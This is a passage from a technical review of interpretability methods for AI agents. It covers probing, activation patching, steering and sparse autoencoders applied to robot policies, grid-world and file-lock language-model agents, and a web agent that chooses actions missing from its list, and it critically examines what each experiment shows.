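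A drop in success can also be misleading. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, replaced OpenVLA's activations with close reconstructions, without deliberately editing any feature. Success fell to 0% at every layer except the last, because OpenVLA chooses from a fixed set of movements and small errors can make it choose the wrong one. Experimenters who edit a feature inside such a reconstruction therefore have to compare the result with both an unedited reconstruction and the original network.

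The team also tested OpenVLA-OFT, a variant that outputs continuous movements, with an empty instruction. Its success rate fell from 98.8% to 12% on tasks that differ only in their goal, but only from 99.2% to 96% on tasks that differ in the object to pick up. Probes could decode the instruction from the activations, but the network hardly needed it in the second group because the scene alone identified the task.

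In another model, $\pi_{0.5}$, a separate module produces the movements. Grant and colleagues copied this module's activations from one task into a run of another, and the robot followed the first task's movements in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. They conclude that the activations encode fixed positions in the workspace. But they overwrote the last two of the module's 18 layers, after which little computation remains, so the robot was almost certain to follow the first task's movements.

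*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) patches the connections through which such a module reads the rest of the network. MolmoBot has 36 of these connections, and patching the one at layer 24 moved the arm's path more than halfway toward the path for a different object. The researchers then trained a version with only the connections at layers 23 to 25. It succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated episodes, compared with 46.9% for the original. When they instead adapted the original to use a single connection, it scored 44.5% with the one at layer 24 and 17.8% with the one at layer 12. The patching covered only the first moment of each task, but it correctly predicted which connections would be enough for whole tasks.

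Failed steering results also need careful interpretation. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) could predict from $\pi_{0.5}$'s representations how much of a task remained, with an $R^2$ of 0.95, but changing this value at the first layer did not make the robot act as if it were further along. They conclude that progress is not steerable. However, probes at later layers also showed no change in progress, so the edit did not last long enough to test whether those layers use the information.

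### What the general-agents theorem proves

Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that a sufficiently general agent's choices reveal how its environment works. For example, suppose pressing a button turns on a light with an unknown probability, and the agent must choose between the goals "the light comes on at most $k$ times in 100 presses" and "it comes on more than $k$ times". A good agent chooses the likelier goal, so if it switches from one to the other when $k$ is about 30, the probability must be about 0.3. However, the theorem may not settle whether agents use world models.

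This procedure works as well for an agent that looks up the right action for every goal in a huge table as for one that simulates the future. Richens and colleagues state that the theorem proves a world model exists in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". The theorem also does not guarantee that editing a feature found by a probe would change any action.

The theorem's guarantee is also weak for rare events. For an ideal agent that can pursue goals 51 sub-goals deep, the theorem allows an error of about 0.02 in a transition probability of 0.01. The recovered probability could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.03, and the agent may know nothing about a rare hazard. The theorem makes no guarantee about hidden conditions such as the wear in TurboSens, or about agents like the one in Crafter, which learned to maximize a single reward instead of pursuing whatever goal it is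 given.

Not all of the assumptions are necessary in practice. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues used agents that failed completely at some goals and still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The procedure can underestimate what an agent knows, because an agent with an accurate world model may plan badly, so its choices reveal little about the model. A probe might still find the information.

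Richens and colleagues also object to using interventions to prove that an agent has a world model. They argue that these tests risk circular reasoning, because requiring the agent to adapt sensibly when researchers change its internal state comes close to assuming that it has a causal world model. The objection is weaker against the narrower claim that a particular feature affects a particular action, because an experiment can show that the claim is false. For example, removing from BERT the information about where a phrase starts left its word predictions intact.

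## Language-model agents in a grid world and a file system

A language model acts as an agent by reading a description of its situation, usually writing out its reasoning, and then giving a command. Information about the world can therefore be in the model's activations or in the written text, and researchers can edit either one. In recent experiments on small models, editing the written reasoning often changed the action, while many edits to the activations had no effect, even where probes could decode a lot of information from them.

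### Information for predicting and information for acting

An agent can often do its task with much less than the full state of the world. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, give the example of a text about objects in boxes. A model needs only one number per box to say how many objects each box holds. Those counts are not enough to predict what happens when someone moves the key to box C, because they don't show which box the key was in.

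The team described such simplifications with *state abstraction*, a theory from reinforcement learning. An abstraction replaces each state with a simpler description, so that some different states share the same description. The value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the largest future reward the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

| What the description preserves | States $s_1$ and $s_2$ may merge if | What it is enough for |
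|---|---|---|
| How the world changes | every action brings the same reward and leads to the same merged states with the same probabilities | Predicting future states |
| The value of each action | $Q^*(s_1,a) = Q^*(s_2,a)$ for every action $a$ | Comparing the long-term effects of actions |
| The best action | the same action is best in both | Choosing the next action |

In their experiments, a model had to move objects along a row of containers until the arrangement matched a target. Further training on this task raised the success rate of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 3.1% to 88.3%. The team then probed the activations from which the models produce their next action. In models that did the task well, probes could read which object to handle next and which direction it was in much better than they could read the contents of all the containers. The network still held the contents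 elsewhere, since a probe could read the objects' locations almost perfectly at the words that name them.

This is another possible explanation for why the board can be decoded from Othello-GPT. The legal moves in Othello nearly determine the board, so a network that keeps only what it needs to predict legal moves has to keep most of the board.

However, the team used only probes. Features such as the next object to handle almost determine the next action, so probes should find them near the output of any model that does the task, whether or not the model uses them to compute its action.

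### Decoded maps and plans

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. They wanted to know whether an agent fails to reach a goal because it isn't pursuing it or because it has a wrong picture of the world. The model received a text drawing of a grid of up to 15×15 squares, showing walls, a goal and its own position, and chose one step at a time.

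Rotating or mirroring the grid made no significant difference to the model's choices. A useless key seemed to attract the model, which took a route with a key on it 67.3% of the time when another route was equally short.

To decode a map, they trained a probe to identify what was in a square, given its coordinates and the activations just before the reasoning began. Running the probe on every square produced a complete map, which was right for about 70% of squares. The maps marked several squares around the true goal as the goal and often missed walls.

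A linear probe reached only 39.1% on 11×11 grids, compared with 75.7% for a probe with a hidden layer. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that the network encodes the map nonlinearly, but the linear probe would probably have failed anyway. It adds a score from the activations to a score from the coordinates, so it cannot detect whether the two match. It could not pick out the goal's square even if the goal's coordinates were perfectly linear in the activations.

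The team then compared the model's actions with the best actions on the decoded map and found that, on average, 82.5% were optimal. Of the actions that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map, so Arghal and colleagues attribute many failures to inaccurate internal maps rather than to a lack of goal-directedness.

That conclusion needs more support. If the model acts on the decoded map, the map should predict its actions better than the true grid does, but the true grid predicts 86.9% of them, averaged over grid sizes. Actions that were wrong on the decoded map were usually right on the true grid (86.6% of them for the smallest grids and 61.1% for the largest), so many of these disagreements are probably probe errors. Some wrong moves will also look right on an inaccurate map by chance, since two of the four directions are often equally good, and the comparison has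 no baseline for this. Arghal and colleagues suggest that choosing a single square for the agent and another for the goal discards the uncertainty in the blurry maps. When they allowed several candidate squares, the maps accounted for more actions than the true grid did, but each additional candidate makes it easier for any action to count as optimal.

After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%. A different probe, which predicted the next ten actions at once, improved from 41.5% to 66.5% accuracy on the next action. Before reasoning, it predicted the next five actions all correctly in 7.3% of cases, and it did worse afterward. Random guessing would succeed in 0.1% of cases, but that is easy to beat because routes often continue in one direction. The activations next to the output seem to shift from describing the grid to describing the next move. The grid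 is still in the prompt, so the drop in map accuracy doesn't mean that the model has lost it.

### The belief-action gap

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured how well gpt-oss-20b's actions fit its decoded beliefs. They used a 9×9 grid in which the agent has to fetch a key to open the door to the goal. The grid has 142 possible states, counting the agent's position, the key and the door.

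Probes supplied the *belief* $q(s)$, an estimated probability for each state $s$. To estimate how much the agent values each state, the team used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backward from an agent's choices. If action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $T(s,a)$, the method looks for values $g$ that make the probabilities

$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{g(T(s,a))}}{\sum_{a'} e^{g(T(s,a'))}}$$

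fit the observed actions as well as possible. The *belief-action gap* is the expected value that the agent gives up by not taking the best action under its decoded belief:

$$R = \max_{a'} \sum_s q(s)\,g(T(s,a')) - \sum_s q(s)\,g(T(s,a)).$$

Suppose the probes assign a 70% probability to the agent being on square A and 30% to square B. The table gives the value of the state each move leads to, and the other two moves are worse.

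| Move | Value from square A | Value from square B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 4 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Right | 1 | 3 | 1.6 |

If the agent goes right, the gap is 2.8 − 1.6 = 1.2. An agent that knew which square it was in would go up from A and right from B, for an expected value of 3.7. The difference, 3.7 − 2.8 = 0.9, is the *value of perfect information*, the part of the loss that comes from uncertainty. The total regret is 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1.

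Okcu and colleagues computed these quantities for 3,194 decisions. For the "before" measurements, they forced the model to act without reasoning. The last two rows cover states that were not in the probes' training data.

| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
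| Position decoded exactly | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position decoded to within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |

The gap shrank even though the probes located the agent less precisely. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

However, a vaguer belief tends to shrink the gap even when the agent's move stays the same. In the example, if the belief changes to 50% for each square and the agent still goes right, both moves have an expected value of 2. The gap then falls from 1.2 to 0, while the value of perfect information rises from 0.9 to 1.5. The measured averages changed in the same directions. Total regret doesn't tend to fall just because the belief is vaguer, and it fell by only 0.099 overall and by 0.030 on states new to the probes.

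The values are also uncertain. The team fitted them separately before and after reasoning. On new states, the two sets of values predicted 29.2% and 45.2% of the model's actions, compared with 25% for random guessing. A gap can therefore be large because the estimated values describe the agent badly. Measuring regret before and after reasoning with the true state and the same values would show more clearly how much the actions improved.

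More direct evidence comes from asking the model about the grid in a separate run. When asked about three decisions where it walked into a wall, the model correctly answered that the direction was blocked. But three cases are very few, and the question may have made the model retrieve information it had not used for the decision.

The team also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose an action. The probability of the action the model eventually took rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through, after six changes on average. These changes rarely came from correcting a mistake about the grid. Only 14 of 682 changes coincided with any of six answers about the current state switching between right and wrong.

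The model's answers about the grid still helped a little to predict mistakes. The team tried to predict whether the model's preferred action would change from good to bad within the next three sentences. Predictions based on the model's preferences and its progress through the reasoning scored 0.273, on a scale where random ranking scores 0.066 and perfect ranking scores 1. Adding the answers raised the score to 0.334.

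### Editing the reasoning and the activations

To test what determines the action, Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, where the model had chosen a different action. The model then assigned an average probability of 60–67% to the action originally chosen with that reasoning, and only 13–17% to the action originally chosen with that prompt.

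The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning and added a one-sentence claim that its second choice was the correct move. This was often enough to change the model's decision. The researchers also edited the activations of up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning so far.

| Edit | How often the action changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Sentence endorsing the second choice, when the eventual action had a probability below 0.7 | 100% |
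| The same sentence, when that probability was at least 0.95 | 62.5% |
| Steering along a direction associated with an action | 3.6% |
| Steering along a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Copying a few dimensions from another run | 0% |
| Copying all activations of these tokens from another run | 20.8% |

Adding a neutral sentence changed the action in 9.6% of cases, so the presence of extra text explains only a small part of the effect. The written reasoning clearly influences the action. But the non-neutral sentence names a move and calls it correct, which is closer to an instruction than to a changed belief about the grid. The result doesn't show which facts in the reasoning the model acts on.

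The failed edits are harder to interpret. The researchers chose these tokens because a probe could read the model's *decisiveness* there, meaning how strongly it favors one action over the others. But the edits tried to change which action the model favors, and tokens that encode decisiveness don't necessarily determine that. A typical complete reasoning text has about 1,480 tokens, so replacing 12 of them leaves nearly all the earlier text available to the model, which may be why even the full swap usually failed.

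Okcu and colleagues had no steering direction known to work in this model, so they could not check whether their method was strong enough. They state that their results do not rule out that the model uses the information. Their experiments also cover only one grid layout, one model and a few layers.

### Keeping track of file locks

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) studied an agent that has to work out the current state from past events. The agent manages three log files and a report, any of which may be locked. It must archive the unlocked log files without touching a locked file, and it must leave the report locked. It sees every lock at the start. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a message names a file whose lock has switched but doesn't give the new state. The prompt contains the whole history, so the agent can always work out which files are locked.

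The two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, can each run with or without reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi also varied how much of the model's earlier text stayed in the prompt. The table shows what share of attempts to move or delete a file broke the lock rule.

| Condition | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| Reasoning, only earlier commands kept | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Reasoning, earlier replies kept without their reasoning | 2.3% | 3.7% |
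| Reasoning, earlier replies and reasoning kept | 1.4% | 3.4% |

Qwen3-8B completed the task in 44% of episodes without reasoning and in 74–76% with it, so the models did not avoid violations simply by doing less. Deleting all reasoning from earlier steps made little difference, which suggests that most of the benefit came from reasoning at the current step. But in episodes twice as long, keeping the earlier reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

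Old notes can also mislead an agent that doesn't reason. In one test, the history contained a correct note that a file was unlocked, and the agent then received a new message that the file's lock had switched. Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its notes in the prompt, compared with 10 without them.

Even with reasoning, Qwen3-8B still moved the file in 21 of the 75 cases. In all 21, the file's lock had already switched earlier in the episode, and the model wrongly concluded in its reasoning that the file was unlocked. After reading this reasoning, Mouseli and Moayedi suspected that the model was confusing the two messages, so they labeled each message with its place in the sequence. In a repeat of the test, unsafe moves fell from 26 with the original wording to 13 with the labels, and the whole reduction came from histories with an earlier switch.

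### When the correct state is not enough

If reasoning helps only because it works out which files are locked, a correct list of the locks should help just as much. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this on 400 saved prompts per model by changing the text just before the command. The table shows violations as a share of attempts.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
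| Dots, one for each token of the model's own reasoning | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Correct table of every file's lock and location | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

The correct table lowered the violation rate, but much less than the model's own reasoning did. The table also made the models attempt far more moves. Qwen3-8B mostly stopped checking files and started moving them, so its total violations rose from 21 to 32.

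The models therefore respond to the table without reliably following the rule about locked files. Errors in ordinary episodes fit this explanation. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B committed 112 violations on log files, and 106 of them involved files that were last described as locked in the prompt and whose locks had not switched since. The model almost always answers correctly when asked about such files, so most of these violations probably happen because it fails to act on the lock's state rather than because it fails to track a change.

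An agent can still need written state even if that state is not enough to make its actions safe. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that keep a written summary of their state, with fields such as the current location and the places already searched. Hiding fields significantly lowered success for seven of the eight groups of fields tested, by up to 36.1 percentage points. The corresponding test in the file system would be to delete the lock information from the prompt, whereas Mouseli and Moayedi added a clearer version of it.

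### Swapping the reasoning between two histories

To find out which parts of its reasoning the agent acts on, Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one log file started out locked. They let the model reason about both versions and then swapped the reasoning between them. In these pairs, the lock never switched.

With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the unlocked file in 45 of 114 pairs and never moved the locked file. With the reasoning from the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. Qwen3.5-9B behaved similarly, moving the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs. The models acted on the supplied reasoning even when the history in their prompt contradicted it.

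The result is less general when the lock has switched once and the agent has to work out its current state. Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped reasoning, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, up from 4 with its own reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the same swap raised moves of the locked file only from 7 to 12 of 303 pairs. Its own reasoning had reduced these moves from 98 to 7 but had not made the model move the unlocked file more often (13 pairs without reasoning and 12 with it).

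The researchers also made a much smaller edit, reversing only the explicit statements about the file's lock in the reasoning. This substantially shifted Qwen3-8B's answers about the lock, but it changed whether the agent moved the file in only one pair across both models. In one example, the edited text listed a file as unlocked but still contained an instruction not to touch it, and the agent left the file alone.

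At this stage, the action seems to depend more on the conclusion than on the facts stated before it. But the researchers edited the text after the model had reached its conclusion, so the lock may well have determined the plan while the model was writing it. Reversing the statement about the lock before the model reaches its conclusion, then letting it continue, would test this.

### Answers and actions depend on different parts of the prompt

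When Qwen3-8B answers without reasoning, asking it which files are locked is an unreliable way to find out what it is acting on after a lock switches. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its answers scored 0.99 for files whose last written lock value was still current, but 0.28 for files whose value was out of date. The second score is below chance, which means that the model tends to give the outdated value.

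Mouseli and Moayedi used activation patching to compare the model's answers with its actions. They took the paired prompts without switches, ended each with either a question about the lock or a request for a command, and did not let the model reason. They then copied activations from the locked version into the unlocked version, one layer and one part of the prompt at a time. For each patch, they measured the recovered fraction, which is 1 when the patch recovers the full difference between the two versions.

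In Qwen3-8B's middle layers, patching the history after the original statement of the lock recovered up to 0.57 of the difference in the action, but at most 0.19 of the difference in the answer. Patching the question recovered up to 0.72 of the difference in the answer. Qwen3.5-9B showed the same pattern. Patching the history recovered 0.39 for the action and at most 0.06 for the answer, and patching the question recovered 0.75 for the answer.

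Part of this contrast comes from the experiment's design. The question names the file, so information about its lock can collect at the name. The request for a command names no file, so the information has to reach the action by some other route. Even so, the results are a good reason not to assume that an agent's answer about the state shows what its action depends on.

The team also patched pairs in which the lock had switched but both outputs still followed the old value. In these pairs, patching the history recovered 0.81 of the difference in Qwen3-8B's action. This is strong evidence that the history affects the action, even though the information it carries is out of date. A large patching effect therefore shows that the agent uses a feature, but the feature's value may still be wrong.

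### Interpreting edits that fail

One of Mouseli and Moayedi's experiments shows why a failed edit does not prove that a feature is unused. In Qwen3-8B, a linear probe at the last token of the question about the lock read the lock's state almost perfectly, scoring 0.98–0.99 in later layers. Patching along the probe's direction recovered at most 2% of the effect of patching the entire token, but patching along the average difference between locked and unlocked versions recovered nearly all of it.

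The two directions contained information about the same lock at the same token but were nearly perpendicular, so the direction that separated locked from unlocked files most accurately was not the one that later layers used. If the researchers had tried only the probe's direction, they could easily have concluded that the answer did not depend on the lock information at that token.

A direction that changes the answer may still have no effect on the action. At the last token of the command's prompt, the directions found for the answer recovered at most 0.02 of the effect on the command, while a direction fitted to the command recovered most of it. Explaining an agent's behavior therefore requires finding and testing directions on the action itself.

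Arghal and colleagues met the same difficulty in their grid world. They moved the agent or the goal so that the best action changed, then patched activations from one version into the other at a single layer. None of 456 such patches changed the action. Patching every layer at once did change it, but when the patch covers the whole drawing of the grid, this is almost the same as giving the model the other grid, so it does not show where the model encodes the relevant feature. The single-layer failures are consistent with the explanation Arghal and colleagues favor, that the information is spread over several layers, but they tested only three layers individually.

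A model may also represent something without using it. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) notes a recent argument that language models can build representations from their prompts that they cannot access for later predictions. To support the conclusion that a model does not use a feature, an experimenter would need an edit that demonstrably changes the feature, persists through later layers, and is strong enough to change the action when applied to a feature the model does use. Successful patches also need checks, because they can create combinations of activations that no prompt produces.

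Mouseli and Moayedi tested three small models, all from one developer. They patched activations only when the models were not reasoning, so the results do not show how activations affect the action while a model reasons. In both environments, the prompt contained everything the agent needed to work out the current state. Earlier notes may matter more when the prompt lacks some of this information, as with a web agent whose prompt no longer includes the pages it visited earlier.

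## A web agent that clicks on things that are not there

The researchers who studied agents in a grid world and a file system built those environments themselves, so they could change one fact without changing anything else. Live websites allow much less control. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tested how far the standard methods can explain a common error in which web agents try to use buttons and search boxes that are not on the page.

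### Choosing from a list

The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, working on tasks from the Online-Mind2Web collection. At each step, its prompt contained the task, a simplified text version of the page, up to three of its own earlier steps and a list of the available actions. The model had to write one sentence of reasoning and then copy an action from the list. Aghzal and colleagues call an action *hallucinated* if it is not on the list. In 300 episodes of up to ten steps each, the model produced 2,071 actions, and 32.6% were hallucinated.

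For example, when the task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car dealer CarMax's website, the model tried to type into a search box that was not on the list, when it could have clicked the "Shop" link. Most often, the model named a plausible element such as "Search", "Explore" or "Find". With the logit lens, also used in the chess study, such words ranked highest from about layer 21 onward. The model seems to choose an element that websites normally have, without matching it to the page.

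A simple program can catch these errors by comparing each action with the list. Changing how the agent answers also makes them less common. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) reports that 34% of the actions of gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, were invalid when it wrote them out in full, but only 2% were when it picked an identifier from a list. However, it then tended to choose arbitrarily when it was unsure, so a valid action is not necessarily sensible. Stronger agents do far better on these tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports a 92.8% success rate on Online-Mind2Web. The error is still a useful test of interpretability methods because it is frequent in the small model and easy to label.

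### Predicting the error before it appears

The team trained linear probes to distinguish hallucinated actions from valid ones, and tested them on episodes not used in training. They read the activations at the end of the prompt, at the start of the *selector* (the code that identifies an element on the page), and at the first token of the selector's value. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the best probe had an AUC of 0.80, at layer 18.

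*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) explains AUC, or "area under the curve", as the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score from the probe than a randomly chosen correct action. Suppose a probe gives two hallucinated actions scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three valid ones scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The hallucinated action has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5.

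Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the model is committed to a hallucinated action before it starts writing. But a probe could reach 0.80 by detecting situations where an error is likely, such as when the task calls for a search and the page has no search box. Comparing the probe with a classifier that uses only simple facts, such as the length of the list and whether the last action failed, would show how much the activations add to the prediction.

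The probes did much better at the start of the selector, even at the first layer. Little computation has happened by that layer, so these probes may partly be detecting the words the model has just written, such as whether the planned action is to type or to click.

Probes trained on some types of error can detect others. Yeats and colleagues trained probes on errors such as wrong values in language models that call software tools. In many of the models, the probes detected other types of error, such as invented tool names, with an AUC above 0.75. However, the probes read the activations after the model had finished writing the call, and the team did not test whether the model uses the information the probes detect.

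### Steering toward valid actions

To test whether the probe's direction affects the action, Aghzal and colleagues steered along it. They had rescaled each activation by its standard deviation $\sigma$ before fitting the probe's weights $w$, so they divided by $\sigma$ again to get a direction in the original activations:

$$\hat{v} = -\frac{w/\sigma}{\lVert w/\sigma \rVert}.$$

The minus sign makes the direction point toward valid actions. The table shows the results for a steering strength of 40.

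| Where the team steered | Layer | Hallucinated actions corrected | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 18 | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Start of the selector | 17 | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| First token of the selector's value | 18 | 46.3% | 19.4% |

If the rates in the middle row held for all actions, steering would lower the share of hallucinations from 32.6% to about 9.5%, and about half of that 9.5% would be new errors caused by steering. The sample is small, since the percentages match 35 of 41 hallucinated actions corrected and 9 of 129 valid ones broken. The setting in that row also gave the best trade-off among the 30 combinations of place and strength the team tried, so its rates may be somewhat optimistic. Doubling the strength corrected nothing and broke 96.9% of the valid actions.

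The result is good evidence that activations at the start of the selector influence whether the model names a real element. The evidence would be stronger if the team had also reported the effect of steering along random directions of the same length. An action counts as "corrected" if the new action is on the list, so steering may just make the model more likely to copy something from the list, whether or not it helps with the task.

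### Attention heads and feed-forward layers

The team then looked for the parts of the network that cause the error. Earlier research on models that answer from supplied documents had traced hallucinations to feed-forward layers (MLPs) whose output outweighed that of the attention heads. Strengthening certain heads and weakening certain MLPs had reduced these hallucinations.

In the web agent, the best of these edits tripled the output of all attention heads in layer 22 and halved the output of the feed-forward sublayers in layers 22 to 24. It corrected 8.9% of hallucinated actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones, which would lower the overall share of hallucinations only from 32.6% to about 31.3%. Tripling the output of the heads in layer 27 as well broke 27.6% of the valid actions.

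Disturbing one component at a time produced invalid actions, but they were unlike the agent's usual ones. When the team multiplied the feed-forward output in layer 15 by ten, one valid selector became "VAR-" followed by a one and a long row of zeros. The agent's natural hallucinations are well-formed names of elements that a website might have. So even if breaking a component causes an error, that doesn't show that the component causes the agent's normal errors.

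Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the computation is spread over many components. This is compatible with the success of steering, because many components can each add a little to the same direction. But comparing 85.4% for steering with 8.9% for editing components exaggerates the difference between the methods, because the team edited components at the first token of the selector's value, where steering corrected only 46.3%.

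### What patching shows about the action list

For activation patching, the team used cases where the model began the selector's value with "Search". They added random noise to one part of the text, then restored the original activations at one layer and position at a time.

| Part of the text with noise | Probability of "Search" with noise | Largest recovery from one restored state |
|---|---|---|
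| Start of the selector | 0.682 | 0.013 |
| Task description | 0.672 | 0.012 |
| Action list | 0.325 | 0.360 |

Only noise in the action list makes much difference, so the list contributes to the model's choice of an element that is not on it. Part of the effect may come from the list's length, since noise in a longer text disturbs more activations. The largest recovery came from restoring the state at layer 27, but this is the last layer, where almost no computation remains before the output, so the recovery is weak evidence of where in the network the model uses the list.

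Patching also does not show which property of the list matters, because noise damages the kinds of element listed, their wording, their order and the length of the list all at once. Changing one property at a time, such as the order or the name of one element, would be closer to swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, which changes a single fact.

### Why matched pairs are hard to build

Patching between two real runs requires a *matched pair*, two inputs that differ in one known way and lead to different actions. Mouseli and Moayedi could build such pairs by changing a single lock, but on live websites a valid action and a hallucinated one usually come from different tasks, pages and histories.

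Aghzal and colleagues tried to construct pairs by removing the model's chosen action from the list and running the model again. The model hallucinated in only 38% of cases. The two runs also diverged quickly: at the next step, the model chose the same action in both runs in 28.1% of pairs, and the pages it had reached shared only about half of their combined vocabulary. Activations from the two runs then differ in so many ways that copying them from one run into the other no longer tests the effect of a single difference.

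The separation rules out patching at later steps, but not at the step where the team removed the action. The two prompts at that step differ in a single list entry, and the 38% of cases that ended in a hallucination could serve as pairs. These cases would be a selected group, however, and removing an entry shifts the position of everything after it. Replacing the entry with one of the same length would avoid that shift. Such pairs could help explain a single decision, but not how an error at step eight grew out of a choice at step two.

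The agent's memory also causes difficulty. In about half of the valid steps, the model had used the same selector value in an earlier step. Noise in the action list did not change these choices, because the model could copy the value from its history. As with the toy Pong agent's two numbers, either source is enough, so damaging one has no visible effect. An experimenter would have to change both the list and the history, and the pair would then differ in two respects.

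Searching existing records for pairs is possible but wasteful. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes a search through 66,000 coding-agent records that found about 1,000 nearly identical pairs, or 1.5%.

Another option is to run the same prompt many times and compare the correct runs with the incorrect ones. Akarlar (2026) did this with a smaller Qwen model in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* and found both outcomes for 27 of 61 prompts. Copying an activation from a correct run into a hallucinating one corrected at most 33.3% of the outputs, compared with 10.4% for running the prompt again. Copying in the other direction made up to 87.5% of correct runs wrong, but this is harder to interpret because the model seldom answered these prompts correctly anyway. For a web agent, this method would guarantee that the runs being compared have the same page and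 history at the first word where they differ.

Researchers can also intervene on the written record instead of the activations. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run, reruns the rest and checks whether the agent now succeeds. This can identify the step that caused the failure without matched activations, but it doesn't show what happened inside the network at that step.

### Sparse autoencoders

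A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to split activations into simpler features without being told what to look for. It is a small network trained to rebuild an activation vector $x$ from a few directions in a large dictionary. As Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, it first computes a strength for each feature and then adds up the corresponding directions $u_i$. In slightly simplified form,

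$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,u_i,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and each $u_i$ has length 1. Training minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most strengths at zero. Ideally, each feature then responds to one recognizable thing.

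Aghzal and colleagues used an existing SAE for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The SAE has 131,072 features, 64 of which are active per token. They looked for the features whose strength differed most between hallucinated and valid actions, and checked which words each feature makes more likely. Most of the top ten features promoted words with no apparent connection to the error. The team suggests that SAEs trained on ordinary text miss concepts that arise only when a model acts in an environment.

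This explanation is plausible, but the test used only one SAE, at the last layer, while steering worked best at layer 17. The SAE's collection, published with Arditi's *Finding Misaligned Persona Features in Open-Weight Models*, also includes one for layer 11. A feature in the middle of the network may also matter without directly promoting a recognizable word.

Other research also suggests that an SAE's training data matters. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that an SAE trained on chat data represented a model's refusal direction with fewer and more interpretable features than one trained on general text. But *SAEPO* (2026) found that an SAE trained on web pages still reconstructed activations well on mathematics and code. The two findings are compatible because an SAE can reconstruct activations accurately while splitting the concept of interest across many features.

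Ahmed and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of robot policies during tasks. They named a feature only if it reliably accompanied a known fact, such as the gripper being near the bowl, and then checked the name on new episodes. When they held a single named motion feature at a high value in OpenVLA, the arm moved as named in at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%, for 12 of the 14 motions tested. SAEs can therefore find features that affect an agent's decisions. A web version would need its own training data and a similar set of checkable facts, such as whether the page has a search box.

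### A numbered list instead of JSON

The original prompt listed the actions in JSON, a structured data format with named fields in brackets. Aghzal and colleagues ran the same 300 tasks with a plain numbered list and the same selectors, and asked the model to answer in the new style. The old probes became substantially less accurate. The table shows the results of steering with the old direction at the start of the selector.

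| Steering strength | JSON: corrected | JSON: broken | Numbered list: corrected | Numbered list: broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% | 41.9% | 2.3% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | 58.1% | 7.0% |

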